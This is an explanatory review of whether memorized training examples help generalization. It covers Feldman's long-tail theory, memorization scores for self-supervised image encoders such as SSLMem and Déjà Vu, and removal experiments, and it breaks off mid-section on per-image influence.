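# Are memorized training examples needed for generalization? Removing the most memorized or random pretraining examples and measuring transfer

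## What does it mean to memorize an example, and why might that help on new data?

A model memorizes a training example when it handles that example well only because the example was in its training set. Generalization is good performance on examples from outside the training set. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, noted that modern neural networks typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data even where accuracy on new data is only 50 to 80%, and that the best classifiers on several standard benchmarks are among those that fit all their training data. He proposed that these models are accurate partly because they memorize. Textbooks, by contrast, have long treated memorization as a threat to generalization, and engineers use regularization, a penalty on complexity, partly to limit it.

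Researchers check this claim with a removal test. They score how strongly a model memorized each training example, delete the highest-scoring ones, and retrain from scratch. They then compare the result with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random examples. The extra loss is how much further performance falls when the memorized examples are removed than when random ones are. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to image encoders pretrained without labels. The answer matters for privacy as well as accuracy, because a model that depends on individual training examples can leak them, and if good performance requires that dependence, protecting the examples will reduce performance.

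### Encoders, pretraining and transfer

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers called a representation. Other programs use the representation instead of the pixels. Much of the training is self-supervised, meaning the training task comes from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. Most of these tasks belong to one of two families.

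Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognize two altered copies of one image as a pair. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) make two copies of each image in a batch using random augmentations, namely cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each copy into a representation, and a small extra network maps that to a shorter vector. The loss falls as the two vectors from one image become more similar, relative to their similarity to the other vectors in the batch. With 4,096 images per batch, each copy is compared with its partner and 8,190 other copies. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the small network and keep the encoder. The choice of augmentations matters a good deal because, with cropping alone, the encoder can often match two crops by their colours without learning much about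 what the picture shows.

Masked autoencoding hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into 196 square patches, hide 75% of them at random, and pass only the remaining 49 to the encoder. A second, smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output together with placeholders for the hidden patches and reconstructs the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. Neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by continuing lines and textures, so the method hides most of the image. The decoder, too, is discarded after pretraining. The mask changes every time, so masking provides most of the variation that cropping and recolouring provide in contrastive learning.

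Both ideas are still in use, often in combination. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled a view-matching method to 7 billion parameters. *PhiJEPA* (Yamada and Tsai, 2026) predicts the representations of hidden patches, whereas He and colleagues predict their pixels. Some view-matching methods, including the original DINO that Wang and colleagues test, don't use the rival images.

Researchers usually evaluate a pretrained encoder with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its representations to predict labels, and report that layer's accuracy. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train its weights on the new task. The two methods can give very different results. The large model from He and colleagues scores 73.5% on the ImageNet photograph collection with a probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the last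 of its 24 blocks gives 81.0%. A contrastive encoder scores higher than this model with a probe, but lower once one or more blocks are fine-tuned. The gap between probing and fine-tuning can be wider in medical imaging. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a best probe score of 0.605 for a pretrained scan encoder, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and 0.840 after fine-tuning. So if removing training examples lowers probe accuracy, the encoder may have lost information, or it may hold the information in a form that a linear layer cannot use.

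Transfer is how well the encoder works on a dataset or task it was not trained for. This may mean classifying images into a new set of classes, or it may mean a dense task, which needs an output for every pixel. For example, segmentation labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, and depth estimation gives each pixel's distance from the camera. Siméoni and colleagues use one frozen encoder for both classification and dense tasks. Transfer makes the question about memorization harder, because remembering an odd photograph of a truck could plausibly help with other odd trucks, but it is much less clear why it should help an encoder separate floor from wall.

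### Memorization, overfitting and verbatim recall

An example's memorization score is the difference between how often models label it correctly when trained on the full dataset and how often they do when trained on the dataset without that example. Each rate is measured over many training runs. If the rates are 95% with the example and 15% without it, the score is 0.80. Feldman introduced this leave-one-out definition for labels and suggests counting a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. A clear photograph of a common dog breed scores near zero, even if models always label it correctly, because they can learn the label from the other dogs in the dataset. Self-supervised encoders don't predict labels, so Wang and colleagues instead compare how close together an encoder places augmented copies of an image with and without that image in training.

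Overfitting is related to memorization, but it describes a whole model whose fit to the training data has come at the expense of new data. Feldman proves that the memorization score, averaged over examples and over random draws of the dataset, equals the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% accuracy on the training set and 80% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.2. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean worse performance on new data, because training accuracy can rise while test accuracy holds steady or rises by less. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates conventional overfitting, which lowers performance, from "benign" overfitting, where a model fits even the noise in its data and still generalizes well.

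When most people hear that a language model has memorized a text, they think of verbatim recall, meaning that the model can reproduce the text word for word. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that testing for this takes only the finished model and the target string. The leave-one-out score, by contrast, needs the training data and repeated retraining. Language researchers use both measures, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the leave-one-out version for text under the name counterfactual memorization.

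The two measures disagree on duplicated text. A model may recite a famous passage of the US Constitution perfectly, yet any one copy of it has a leave-one-out score of about zero, because near-copies remain in the training set when that copy is deleted. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that some experiments count such passages as unseen text, even though near-copies in the training data effectively make them members of it. Everything below uses the leave-one-out sense, in which an encoder can memorize an image even if no one can recover the image from the encoder.

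### The long-tail theory

In Feldman's explanation, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species, seen from different angles, in flight or in foliage. These subpopulations need not match categories that a person would name. A few are common and many are rare, which is what "long tail" means. In a training set of *n* examples drawn from this mixture, some subpopulations appear exactly once, and we call their only examples singletons.

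If the rest of the data gives no clue to a singleton's label, a model can get it right only by memorizing it. Whether this helps on new data depends on how rare the singleton's subpopulation is. If the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/*n*, about one in *n* new examples will come from it, and the memorized label will be useful for them. Feldman calls such a singleton atypical. If the frequency is far below 1/*n*, he calls the singleton an outlier, and the memorized label will almost never be useful. Both kinds look the same in the training set because each appears only once, so a model has to memorize the outliers as well to get the benefit of the atypical examples.

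An example with numbers shows how much is at stake. Take 50,000 training examples and 10,000 rare subpopulations, each with frequency 1/50,000, so that together they make up 20% of the data. The chance that a given one appears exactly once is

50,000 × (1/50,000) × (1 − 1/50,000)^49,999 ≈ 0.368,

so about 3,679 of them are singletons. Since each accounts for 1/50,000 of test cases, they cover about 7.4% of the test data. That is the ceiling on the cost of not fitting them: a learner that gets every one of these subpopulations wrong loses 7.4 percentage points, and one that guesses among ten equally likely labels loses about 6.6. Roughly as many subpopulations never appear in training at all, and no amount of memorizing helps with those.

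If another 10% of the data comes from outliers, subpopulations so rare that none is likely to recur, the number of singletons rises by about 5,000 to 8,679. Fewer than half of these are useful, and the average frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is now 0.42/50,000. Fitting singletons therefore still helps on average, and fitting a useless one does no harm in this model, so the best policy is to fit them all.

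Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. For examples that occur once, it reads

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the algorithm gets wrong),

where the excess is measured against the best possible algorithm, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that exactly one example of it appeared. For a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common of 50,000 subpopulations has frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and with 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. Singletons make up about 17% of the training set. An algorithm that does not fit them falls short of the optimum by about 7 percentage points in a ten-class problem where the optimum itself errs 15% of the time.

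According to the theorem, ignoring singletons adds negligible error if the distribution has no weight near frequency 1/*n*. This holds even when there are many singletons, because they are all outliers. "Necessary" here means necessary for a learner that does not know the frequencies. Feldman gives an example in which half the data comes from subpopulations of frequency 1/*n* and half from subpopulations of frequency 1/*n*². An algorithm that fits only half of its training set falls more than 13 points short of optimal accuracy, while one that knew which examples were outliers could skip them and lose at most 1/*n*.

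The same argument applies to some mislabelled examples. To the learner, a photograph of an unusual bird labelled "plane" is just another singleton. Fitting the given label is the better bet as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. Feldman's bound still holds, with the extra error from not fitting scaled down by the margin of confidence in the label. When a mislabelled example comes from a crowded subpopulation, however, the learner can infer the correct label from neighbouring examples, and memorizing the wrong one can hurt accuracy on new data.

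Li and colleagues object that current accounts group valid rare examples with noise, although the two affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. This doesn't seem to undermine the theorem, which assumes that the learner can't tell them apart, but it is a stronger objection to that assumption. Real images have structure that Feldman's basic model leaves out, and the survey describes diagnostics meant to separate valid rare examples from outliers, such as how much separately trained models disagree about an example. The better these diagnostics work, the less a learner has to memorize indiscriminately.

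Another condition, the most important one for encoders, is that fitting a training example must also improve predictions on similar examples. Feldman calls this coupling. New data never contains the exact pixels of a training photograph, so changing a classifier's answers only on its training images would not change its accuracy on new data. Coupling holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when subpopulations form tight clusters, and Feldman proves it for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions when the subpopulations point in sufficiently different directions. He argues that it is likely for deep networks but does not prove it.

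### From labels to representations

That argument depends on labels, which a self-supervised encoder does not use. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues adapt it to use the set of augmented copies of each image instead. A typical image's copies overlap with those of other training images, so an encoder trained without the image still places its copies fairly close together, and the memorization score is low. An isolated image's copies don't overlap with those of any other image, so only an encoder trained on that image learns to place them close together, and the score is high. Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in a small synthetic demonstration with two clusters, each with one outlier. Training with the outliers lowers the distance between copies in the regions around them, while training without them lowers it only in the clusters.

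Why would that help with new images? The core of the answer is a short inequality with three ingredients:

- The encoder *f* places any two augmented copies of the outlier *x* within distance *c* of each other.
- The encoder is Lipschitz with constant *L*, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the representation by at most *L* times as much.
- A new image *z* lies at distance β from the nearest augmented copy of *x*.

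Call that nearest copy *x*′. The step from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*′) is at most *c*, the step from *f*(*x*′) to *f*(*z*) is at most *L*β, and so

distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*z*) ≤ *L*β + *c*.

To relate distance to accuracy, Wang and colleagues assume a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation. They also assume that *x* is the only training example in its class, so the class average is *f*(*x*), and that new images near *x* belong to the same class. For example, if *c* = 0.1, *L* = 2 and β = 0.05, the representation of *z* is within 0.2 of its class average. The classifier will then label *z* correctly if every other class average is more than 0.4 from *f*(*x*).

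This much is proved, given the assumptions, but the argument also depends on a comparison that is not proved. Wang and colleagues compare an algorithm that memorizes *x* with one of equal complexity that memorizes it less. The second has no guarantee that copies of *x* stay within *c*, so they conclude that its representations of *x* and *z* will "likely" lie further apart and that its classifiers are unlikely to all do well on the nearby images. But the copies could stay within *c* even without a guarantee. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the result as a "potential correlation" between memorization and generalization error and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

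The inequality also contains no memorization score. It favours any encoder that keeps copies of *x* close together, however it does so. An encoder that had learned from other images to ignore cropping and colour would satisfy the same bound with a memorization score of zero. So would a useless encoder that gave every image the same representation, which only the assumption of well-separated class averages rules out. Memorization enters the argument through the premise that an encoder can achieve a small *c* for an isolated image only by memorizing it. That is plausible for small datasets with odd images in them, but less so as the dataset grows and fewer images are isolated. The argument also covers only classification of images close to *x*, not segmentation or depth estimation.

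### Combining what was memorized

If a memorized example helps only with its near neighbours, we would expect it to help little on a different dataset. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, suggest how the benefit could extend further. A model that memorizes two rare features from separate training examples may be able to handle a new case that contains both, even though the training data contained nothing like that case.

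They prove this for linear models. Each example is a sparse mix of features, some common and some very rare, and the target is a weighted sum of them. When feature frequencies fall off fast enough, most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The examples with only common features determine the common weights. In an example with one rare feature, subtracting the common features' contribution from the target leaves the rare feature's contribution, so a single appearance is enough to recover its weight. If the targets have noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a test example with *t* such rare features grows in proportion to σ²*t*, up to a logarithmic factor.

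Small neural networks behave similarly if they have the right architecture. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to predict the sum of three handwritten digits, and added to the training data ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing once. The test cases contained two of these characters together. Three networks that process each image separately before combining the results reached test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers added strong weight decay, a form of regularization that discourages memorization, the training loss rose only to between 0.02 and 0.05, but the test loss rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixes the three images from its first layer, could not recombine the characters it had memorized, and its test loss was about 23 with or without strong weight decay.

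The experiment is only suggestive for encoders, because its setup differs from theirs. The test uses the same characters as training, so it measures recombination of familiar characters rather than recognition of a new drawing. Weight decay also changes more about a network than its memory for rare items. Zhou and colleagues add that their networks are small and supervised, and that memorization can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or coincides with something else by chance. Still, this work offers the best available account of why memorized images might matter for transfer to data unlike them.

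### What removal tests should find

The long-tail theory predicts that deleting the most memorized training examples will lower accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting all 3,679 useful singletons lowers accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points, because each is the only training example from its subpopulation. Deleting 3,679 random examples lowers it by about 0.6 points, because most of them leave similar examples behind and only about 281 of the rare subpopulations disappear. The extra loss from deleting the singletons is therefore up to 6.8 points. It should fall mainly on test cases that resemble the deleted examples or, if Zhou and colleagues are right, on cases that combine their features. For encoders, the argument of Wang and colleagues implies an extra loss on new datasets as well, at least where those contain images near the deleted ones. An extra loss of about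 zero would suggest that little of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*, or that the model doesn't need its singletons. A negative extra loss would suggest that many of the highest-scoring examples were mislabelled or otherwise harmful.

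## How is an encoder's memorization of one image measured?

To run a removal test, researchers first need to rank the training images by how strongly the model memorized them. For labelled data they can use the leave-one-out score from Feldman. Let *A* be the training algorithm, *S* the training set, and (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) the *i*-th image and its label. The score is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ] − Pr[*h*′(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ],

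where *h* is a classifier that *A* trains on *S*, and *h*′ is one that *A* trains on *S* without example *i*. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights.

Without labels, there is no *y*ᵢ to put into the formula, and no single representation is the correct one. The training loss is a poor substitute because it depends on the decoder or the small extra network, which researchers discard after pretraining, and because its units differ between methods.

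Another option is to attach a linear probe and apply the label-based score to the probe's predictions. An experiment on labelled data suggests that this would miss nearly all of the memorization. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, which contains 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They then froze every layer but the last and retrained the last layer many times on random subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The frozen layers had already placed the memorized images close to others of the same class, so including them in the last layer's training data made little difference. Detecting an encoder's memorization of an image therefore requires comparing encoders trained with and without that image.

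### Alignment loss and SSLMem

Wang and colleagues base their score on augmentations, which all the self-supervised methods they study use in some form. For an encoder *f* and an image *x*, the alignment loss is

L(*f*, *x*) = average of *d*(*f*(*x*′), *f*(*x*″)) over random pairs *x*′, *x*″ of augmented copies of *x*,

where *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance. They first scale every representation to length 1, so the distance is at most 2.

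Contrastive training lowers this distance directly. The connection is looser for masked autoencoders, which never compare two copies. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier theoretical work, according to which the network has to rebuild the same image from two different masks, and most of the matching has to happen in the encoder because the decoder is less than a tenth of its size. They leave out other properties that training encourages, such as spreading different images apart, because those describe the whole collection of representations, not one image.

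The memorization score, SSLMem, is then

*m*(*x*) = average of L(*g*, *x*) over encoders *g* trained without *x* − average of L(*f*, *x*) over encoders *f* trained with *x*.

The order of subtraction is the reverse of Feldman's because a lower loss is better. A positive score means that training on the image brought its copies closer together than training on the other images did. *Captured by Captions* (2025) adapts the score to encoders trained on image-caption pairs.

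In this example with invented numbers, the typical image is a car seen from the side, and the atypical one is a car under a tarpaulin. We take three augmented copies of each image, which gives three distances per image, and average those distances.

| Image | Loss with the image in training | Loss without it | Difference | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the side | (0.28 + 0.30 + 0.32) / 3 = 0.30 | (0.31 + 0.34 + 0.37) / 3 = 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
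| Car under a tarpaulin | (0.30 + 0.34 + 0.38) / 3 = 0.34 | (0.84 + 0.90 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The ordinary car has the lower alignment loss after training, but the encoder barely memorized it, because an encoder can learn nearly as much about it from images of other cars. So a low alignment loss alone is not evidence of memorization.

The last column divides each difference by the range of all the differences (the largest minus the smallest). If the largest difference in the dataset is 0.60 and the smallest is −0.20, the range is 0.80, and the two scores in that column are 0.05 and 0.70. Dividing every difference by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a removal test would delete the same images with or without this step.

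The scaling does affect comparisons between encoders. If one outlier image had a difference of 1.40, the range would double to 1.60 and every other score would halve, even though the other images' differences had not changed. An average of 0.31 for one training method and 0.34 for another is therefore weak evidence that the second memorizes more.

A follow-up paper, *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024), instead divides each image's difference by the sum of its two losses. This can change the ranking. The car under the tarpaulin gets 0.56 / 1.24 ≈ 0.45. A third image with losses of 0.50 and 0.10 has a smaller difference, 0.40, but a higher score, 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. The original score favours images whose crops look very unlike each other, because the distance between their crops starts larger and can fall further. Neither score is obviously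 the right one for a removal test.

### Two encoders instead of thousands

Computing the leave-one-out score exactly would mean training several encoders without each image in turn. Feldman and Zhang estimate that the label-based version would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples, so they instead train a few thousand models on random subsets. Even a few thousand runs take a lot of compute for self-supervised encoders, which Wang and colleagues train for 600 passes over the smaller datasets. They use only two encoders, *f* and *g*, to score many images at once.

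CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Both encoders train on the same 40,000 images. Only *f* trains on another 5,000, the candidates, and only *g* trains on the last 5,000. A candidate's score is its alignment loss under *g* minus its alignment loss under *f*, each estimated from five random augmentations. Wang and colleagues also score 5,000 test images that neither encoder trained on. The mean scores for a masked autoencoder with a small vision transformer encoder were as follows.

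| Images | *f* trained on them | *g* trained on them | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | yes | no | 0.307 |
| Shared images | yes | yes | −0.001 |
| Test images | no | no | 0.100 |
| Replacements | no | yes | −0.312 |

The replacements are an addition to the definition, which only requires leaving the candidates out of *g*'s training. Wang and colleagues found that *g* aligned images worse in general when it had 10% less data, which would have raised the score of every candidate, including those that *f* had not memorized. With the replacements, both encoders train on 45,000 images.

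Three of the four means are as expected. The mean score is high for images that only *f* saw, equally far below zero for images that only *g* saw, and about zero for images that both saw. The mean for test images is harder to explain. The two encoders trained on equally many images from the same source, so neither should align new images better, and the mean should be near zero. Wang and colleagues describe the test scores as close to zero, although the mean is significantly above zero in their own statistical test. They attribute the gap between test and shared images to neither encoder having seen the test images. That could explain why the test scores vary more, but not why their mean is positive.

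The most likely explanation is that this particular *f* happened to align unfamiliar images better than this particular *g*. If so, part of the candidates' 0.307 may have the same cause. The ranking would not change if this offset every candidate's score by the same amount, but it would if the offset were larger for unusual images. We can't tell which is true from a single pair of encoders.

Another problem is that the two encoders differ by 5,000 images instead of one. Suppose a candidate has one near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset. Its true leave-one-out score is close to zero if *f* trained on the duplicate too. But there is about a 10% chance that the duplicate is also a candidate, in which case *g* trained on neither image and both get high scores. For an image with three near-duplicates, the chance that all three are candidates is about 0.1%. The design therefore seems to be a reasonable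 approximation for most images, if the encoders are not too noisy.

### The removal test uses a different split

For the main removal test on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues instead train *f* and *g* on separate halves of the dataset, with 25,000 images each. They then rank the images in *f*'s half and delete up to 16,000 of them. The 40,000-image split provides only 5,000 candidates to score per pair of encoders, which is too few for this test.

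In their appendix, however, Wang and colleagues reject separate halves for measuring memorization because it is "harder to attribute" a difference in behaviour to individual images when the encoders differ in every training image. By the near-duplicate calculation, separate halves give an image with one near-duplicate a 50% chance of a misleadingly high score, up from 10%, and an image with three a 12.5% chance, up from 0.1%. The reverse error also becomes more common. If the only near-duplicate is in *g*'s half, the image gets a low score even though *f* had nothing else to learn it from.

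So the images at the top of the removal list probably include members of small groups as well as true singletons. The test still has some use, because members of small groups are also rare. But deleting a whole group removes a subpopulation that could still be represented after losing any single image. The resulting drop in transfer would reflect the removal of rare data more than memorization in the leave-one-out sense.

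Wang and colleagues checked how much the score depends on the amount of shared data. For a contrastive encoder, the average score was 0.325 when the two training sets shared 35,000 images, 0.339 with 40,000 and 0.337 with 42,500. They conclude that 40,000 is enough. These averages are close together, with standard deviations of about 0.01, but the check did not include overlaps near zero. It also doesn't show whether the same images score highest at each overlap, which matters for a removal test.

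### How stable is the ranking?

Wang and colleagues compare rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

They ranked the same 5,000 candidates with four self-supervised encoders, trained with masked autoencoding, contrastive learning and two versions of DINO. Tau between encoders was 0.21 to 0.26, which means that two encoders order about 60 to 63% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement is real but not strong, and it is highest for encoders that share a training method or an architecture. They also used SSLMem to rank the candidates with networks trained with labels, after removing the last layer. Tau between those rankings and the self-supervised ones was only 0.07 to 0.11.

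Wang and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and supervised training memorize different images. They may be right, but the disagreement they measured could largely be noise, because even two supervised rankings in the same comparison match poorly. Two supervised networks with the same architecture, one trained for 10 passes over the data and the other for 100, produce rankings that agree at a tau of only 0.13. The comparison has no baseline in which the same method is run twice with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between methods would also appear between reruns of one method.

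Studies that train many more models get much steadier rankings. Feldman and Zhang made their label-based estimates on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 runs each time, and found nearly the same memorized images. The memorized images also overlapped strongly between architectures. For text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares scores from subsets of its 400 models with scores from the full set. With 192 models, the Spearman rank correlation (on which 1 also means identical order) is at least 0.992. By comparison, Wang and colleagues repeat each experiment with three random seeds.

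If the memorization ranking is unstable, random errors put some weakly memorized images on the deletion list and leave some strongly memorized ones off it. The list then more closely resembles a random sample, which shrinks the extra loss in transfer performance compared with removing random images. An extra loss measured with a noisy ranking therefore suggests a larger true effect than the same loss measured with a precise one. Systematic errors, such as those caused by small groups of similar images, could make the extra loss either larger or smaller.

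SSLMem and the label-based score often pick different images, even without noise from retraining. Wang and colleagues computed both scores on the same pair of supervised networks and compared lists of the 10 to 200 highest-scoring images. Between 35 and 50% of the images appeared on both lists, far more than expected by chance (4% for the top 200 of 5,000). For lists of 75 images or fewer, the two rankings were not significantly related. Feldman's theory is about the images that the label-based score selects, so it doesn't necessarily apply to those that SSLMem selects.

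Measures can disagree even more than this. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) scores each image by how accurately a network predicts a label assigned to it at random. On CIFAR-100, these scores have no correlation with the label-based ones. According to the paper, this is because a random label has no connection to the image, so the measure detects memorization whether or not it is useful, while Feldman's score depends on how well the other examples predict the true label.

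The result also depends on which part of the encoder researchers score. In the localization study, Wang and colleagues listed the 100 most memorized images separately for each layer of a small convolutional encoder. The lists for the last two convolutional layers had 94 images in common, but those for the first and last had only 16. Scoring the final output makes sense for transfer, since that is what a probe uses. The match is imperfect for transformers, though, because SSLMem covers all 257 vectors that the small transformer outputs, while a classification probe uses only one. Wang and colleagues included all 257 so that the score would not favour any one task.

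The choice of augmentation seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues scored a contrastive encoder with rotations, noise or colour removal instead of its training augmentations, the average memorization score fell from 0.339 to between 0.298 and 0.328.

### Déjà Vu memorization

*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) studies memorization as a privacy question, testing whether an encoder given only the background of a training photograph reveals what else was in it. In one example, the background is a patch of open water and the missing object is a dam. An encoder that trained on this photograph places the water close to pictures of dams, whereas one that has only learned what tends to appear near water might suggest a sea turtle or a submarine.

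Meehan and colleagues use two encoders trained on separate sets of images and a third, labelled set that neither has seen. They take a crop of a training image that excludes the main object. With each encoder, they find the 100 labelled images whose representations are closest to the crop's and predict the object's class as the most common class among them. The image counts as memorized if the prediction is right with the encoder that trained on it and wrong with the other. If both predictions are right, the object's class can be inferred from the background without training on that image, and the image counts as correlated.

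After 1,000 passes over the data, more than 15% of the training images counted as memorized by VICReg, a view-matching method that uses no rival images. For less than 5%, only the encoder that had never seen the image got it right, which gives an estimate of how often such a result occurs by chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg memorized at least 10% of its training set. Memorization grew about threefold between 250 and 1,000 passes, while the gap between a linear probe's training and test accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues see a similar pattern with SSLMem, which keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off.

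In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, masked autoencoders have the lowest SSLMem score but the highest rate of Déjà Vu memorization on both datasets.

| Method | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Déjà Vu, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Déjà Vu, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 0.307 | 27.4% | 0.271 | 21.3% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 0.309 | 20.1% |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 0.311 | 20.6% |

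Wang and colleagues suspect that heavy masking teaches the network to link fragments of background with objects, and that the Déjà Vu test then picks up these links. This explanation is odd if they ran the full test, which uses a second encoder to subtract such links. In describing the measure, they mention only whether the neighbours' labels agree.

The reversal rests on small differences, since the Déjà Vu rates are within about two percentage points of each other, with standard deviations of up to 1.5 points. The masked autoencoder's low SSLMem score may also be due more to how well it was trained than to masking, as its probe accuracy on ImageNet was 60%, against 68% for DINO. When the localization study stopped training early so that both had an accuracy of about 60%, their average scores in the last block were 0.274 and 0.271.

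The two measures disagree more about the other methods. DINO and VICReg have the same SSLMem score on CIFAR-10, while Meehan and colleagues find large differences between methods, with VICReg among the highest and the contrastive method among the lowest. Much of this is because their main results use the output of the small extra network. In the encoder, Déjà Vu memorization nearly disappears for VICReg but stays about the same for the contrastive method.

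SSLMem has a practical advantage for a removal test because it needs no labels and no single main object in each picture. The Déjà Vu test also measures something slightly different. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) shows that an image can count as memorized under one definition and not under the other. For example, with near-duplicates, an encoder may reveal the object in both copies although neither has a high leave-one-out score.

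Kokhlikyan and colleagues also replace the second encoder with an ordinary classifier that guesses the object from the background, so they can test published encoders without retraining them. The published encoders memorized less overall than similar ones trained on a subset of the data. But Meehan and colleagues found almost no change in memorization between 100,000 and 500,000 training images, so it is unclear how memorization changes with the size of the training set. The CIFAR-10 removal test uses 25,000 images per encoder, which is below that range.

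## What did the first removal tests, on labelled data, find?

Feldman and Zhang designed the removal test to check the long-tail theory on real images. They trained classifiers on labelled images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and measured accuracy on each dataset's own test set. This tests generalization to new images from the same source as the training data, not transfer to other datasets.

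### Scoring every image with the same models

To estimate the leave-one-out scores, Feldman and Zhang draw a random 70% of the training set, train a model on it, and repeat with a new random subset. They did this 4,000 times each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 times for ImageNet. Any given image is in about 70% of the subsets, so the same collection of models can score all the images:

score of image *i* = (share of models trained with *i* that label it correctly) − (share of models trained without *i* that label it correctly).

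Suppose a CIFAR-100 photograph shows a bee from an odd angle. About 2,800 of the 4,000 models were trained on it, and about 1,200 were not. If 2,744 of the first group (98%) and 264 of the second (22%) label it "bee", its memorization score is 0.98 − 0.22 = 0.76.

The number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of images. A score that compares 2,800 models with 1,200 others has a standard error of at most about 0.017. For ImageNet, with half as many runs, the standard error is at most about 0.024.

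The 70% subset size is a compromise, because larger subsets make the models more like one trained on all the data but leave fewer models that have not seen a given image. It also affects the scores of images with near-duplicates. Suppose an image has one near-duplicate in the training set, and a model labels the image correctly only if it trained on at least one of the two. About 70% of the models that did not see the image still saw the duplicate, so the image scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whereas its leave-one-out score on the full dataset would be zero. With two near-duplicates, the score drops to 0.09. The estimator can therefore count some members of pairs as memorized, but it mostly excludes images from larger groups.

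The method takes a lot of computing time. Based on the training times Feldman and Zhang list, the CIFAR-100 runs would take up to about 16,000 hours on a single graphics processor, and the ImageNet runs up to about 800,000. They also had to use training recipes that were worse than the best available at the time. With all the data, their models reached about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 73% on ImageNet.

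### Deleting memorized images in bulk

Feldman and Zhang then ran the removal test at several score thresholds. They repeated the retraining 100 times on the two smaller datasets and five times on ImageNet.

About 32% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, or about 410,000, scored at least 0.3 for memorization. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The difference of about 0.8 points is in the direction that the long-tail theory predicts, but it is small. Feldman and Zhang tested on 50,000 images, so deleting the memorized images instead of random ones caused a net increase of about 400 test errors, or about one for every thousand training images deleted.

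The gap is small partly because many of the memorized images are useless. Feldman and Zhang looked at images with scores near 1 and found a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Deleting a mislabelled picture does little harm and may help. The earlier worked example, in which the extra loss reached 6.8 points, assumed that researchers could delete only the useful singletons, which nobody can do with real data.

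Removing a random 32% of the dataset also removes about 32% of the memorized images. If only those images mattered, and if their contributions added up, random removal would lower accuracy by 0.32 × 3.4 ≈ 1.1 points. It actually lowered it by 2.6 points, so images with low memorization scores must matter too when enough of them are removed together. Removing one of ten similar photographs can have no effect, but removing a third of every such group makes the network somewhat less accurate.

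An extra loss of 0.8 points could have causes other than the one in the theory. Perhaps a network learns more about the boundaries between classes from difficult images, whether or not any test image resembles them. Deleting memorized images may also unbalance the dataset, since classes with varied images lose more of them, while random deletion takes about the same share from every class. The bulk test can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only the total effect.

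### Pairs of training and test images

The long-tail theory also predicts that the damage should fall mainly on test images that resemble the deleted ones. To check this, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image on each test image:

influence of *i* on *j* = (share of models trained with *i* that label *j* correctly) − (share of models trained without *i* that label *j* correctly).

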